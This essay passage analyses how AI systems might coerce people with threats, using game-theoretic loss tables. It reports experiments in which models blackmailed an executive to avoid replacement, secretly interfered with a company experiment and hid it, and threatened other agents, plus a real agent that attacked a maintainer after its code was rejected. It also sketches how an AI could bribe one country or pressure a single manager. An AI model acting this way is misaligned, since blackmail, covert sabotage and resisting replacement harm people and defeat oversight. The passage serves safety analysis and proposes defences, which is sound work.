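Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because much stronger ones would have as little need to bargain as a person stepping on an anthill. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* has always pictured an AI disaster as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. If that is right, bargaining models leave out the worst danger.

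Other sceptics doubt that superior ability brings power at all. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a 2024 review of arguments that malign AI agents will control the future, notes that people do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. A chess program beats its owner every time without gaining power over them. But a chess program doesn't make demands or run anything its owner depends on, so the comparison may not apply to an AI that does both. AI Impacts considers the scenario plausible but not guaranteed.

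### One government or many

So far we have treated people as a single vetoer, but nobody can speak for all of humanity. Suppose three countries depend on the AI, and any one of them could give it what it wants. If one does, all three lose 60. A country that refuses also loses 30 from a blackout.

| What the countries do | Loss to each country that agrees | Loss to each country that refuses |
|---|---|---|
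| All three refuse | – | 30 |
| One agrees and two refuse | 60 | 90 |
| All three agree | 60 | – |

If all three refuse, none of them can gain by giving in alone. But a country that expects another to give in will lose 60 anyway, and it can avoid the blackout by giving in as well. All three may therefore agree to terms that leave them worse off than if they had all refused. The AI can also end their joint refusal by offering a bribe worth 40 to the first country that agrees. That country then loses only 20, which is less than it would lose in a blackout.

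If the AI needs all three countries, perhaps because one makes the chips, another has the site and the third has the electricity, any one of them can stop it by refusing. Suppose each country would lose 20 by meeting the AI's demand. Two of them would lose 30 in a blackout, but the third would lose only 10 because it has hydroelectric plants that the AI does not control. The third country refuses, and the AI doesn't get what it wants. The other two, which would have accepted the demand, then suffer a blackout and may put pressure on the third to give in.

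Legally requiring many parties to consent helps only if no single person can hand over what the AI wants. If the manager of one data center can do it, the AI may not need to threaten a country. It only has to make refusal bad enough for the manager, who suffers little of the harm from giving in.

### Models that make threats

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports experiments from 2025 in which models could threaten one person in this way. Each model managed the email of a fictional company, and the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another one. Anthropic wrote the scenarios so that blackmail appeared to be the only way the model could protect itself or its goal. It tested 16 models 100 times each. In one version, the company's plans also conflicted with a goal the model had been given, and in another the model only faced replacement.

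| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflict of goals and a replacement | Blackmail rate with a replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

When there was neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 by asking it to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive 55.1 percent of the time when it said the situation was real, and 6.5 percent when it said it was a test. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in actual use.

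These experiments measured how often models make threats but not how often people give in to them. The executive only had to cancel the replacement, which is easier to demand than a new data center. But the model would still have known about the affair the next day, so he had little assurance that the threats would stop.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Training on situations very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve behavior on a separate assessment. Teaching models the reasons for acting well carried over better. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits still can't rule out an AI choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

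Models from other companies have also improved on this test, or may have learned to recognize it. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), none of 48 responses from several companies' models took the harmful action in the blackmail and espionage scenarios. The experimenters think a real test would need harder, less well-known scenarios. In *From 8B to Frontier*, more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18 to 68 percent.

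Some AI models get their way without threatening anyone. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one run, it reasoned that if it openly canceled the job, the staff would restart it. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in 2 of 20 runs and told the team both times. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behavior, so these figures don't measure how often models would interfere in ordinary use. The covert cases are closer to a fait accompli than to an ultimatum, and whoever holds the veto can't refuse something they don't know about.

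An AI agent has also tried to coerce a real person. In February 2026, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected code for matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him. His account in the AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. His follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, leaves open whether a human had told the agent to retaliate. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to a post copied on the Longterm Wiki.

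In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to get another's approval. Depending on the model, the first agent made conditional threats in none to nearly all of the conversations. When the second agent refused despite a threat, it called out the coercion 80 percent of the time and said 77 percent of the time that the threat had no bearing on its decision. Agents that approved never gave the threat as their reason, though it may still have influenced them.

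In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. These models were well behind the best ones of late 2026, and no real lives were at stake in the simulations. But if governments relied on such models for advice in a real crisis, an AI's threat might be more likely to start a fight than to win a concession.

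### What people can change

People can reduce *L* by keeping manual controls, spare equipment and engineers who regularly practice using them. To prevent the AI from getting its data center, they have to bring *L* below 20. Cutting the time needed to restore the grid from ten weeks to six would be enough, since it would lower *L* to 18, but cutting it to eight weeks would lower *L* only to 24. The AI must also have no control over these preparations, or it could let them decay before making its demand.

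A second AI could take over from the first faster than engineers could, provided it already had access to the grid and people had tested it there. It would be a poor safeguard if it had the same goals as the first, as another copy of the same model might. People's chances of allying with one AI against another also depend on whether AIs can cooperate more easily with each other than with people, a question Bales leaves open.

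Governments can agree in advance to refuse certain demands, such as a demand to give up the ability to switch an AI off. In the example with three countries, the first country to agree lost only 20 after the AI's bribe. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 50 for giving in, that country would lose 70, so it would rather endure the blackout. But if the AI carries out its threat anyway, people lose 30 when giving in might have lost them only 20. Committing to refuse therefore makes most sense when giving in would do more harm than the threat, or would make the next threat worse.

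Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, so that the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win a conflict, and capping how capable AIs become. A cap would give people less reason to fight early for fear of what an AI might demand later.

People can also keep any one system from controlling what happens after a refusal. Oregon's safety net kept schools open after a failed vote. Similarly, a power grid could keep running on its last safe settings if the AI stopped work, with people controlling the switches that cut off the supply. The AI could still propose changes, but people could refuse them without losing electricity.

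Dividing the work between several AIs can help or hurt, depending on how people divide it. Suppose one AI runs the power stations and another runs the transmission lines. The grid needs both, so either AI could cause a blackout alone, and people would face two possible threats instead of one. People would be safer if each AI could run the whole grid without the other.
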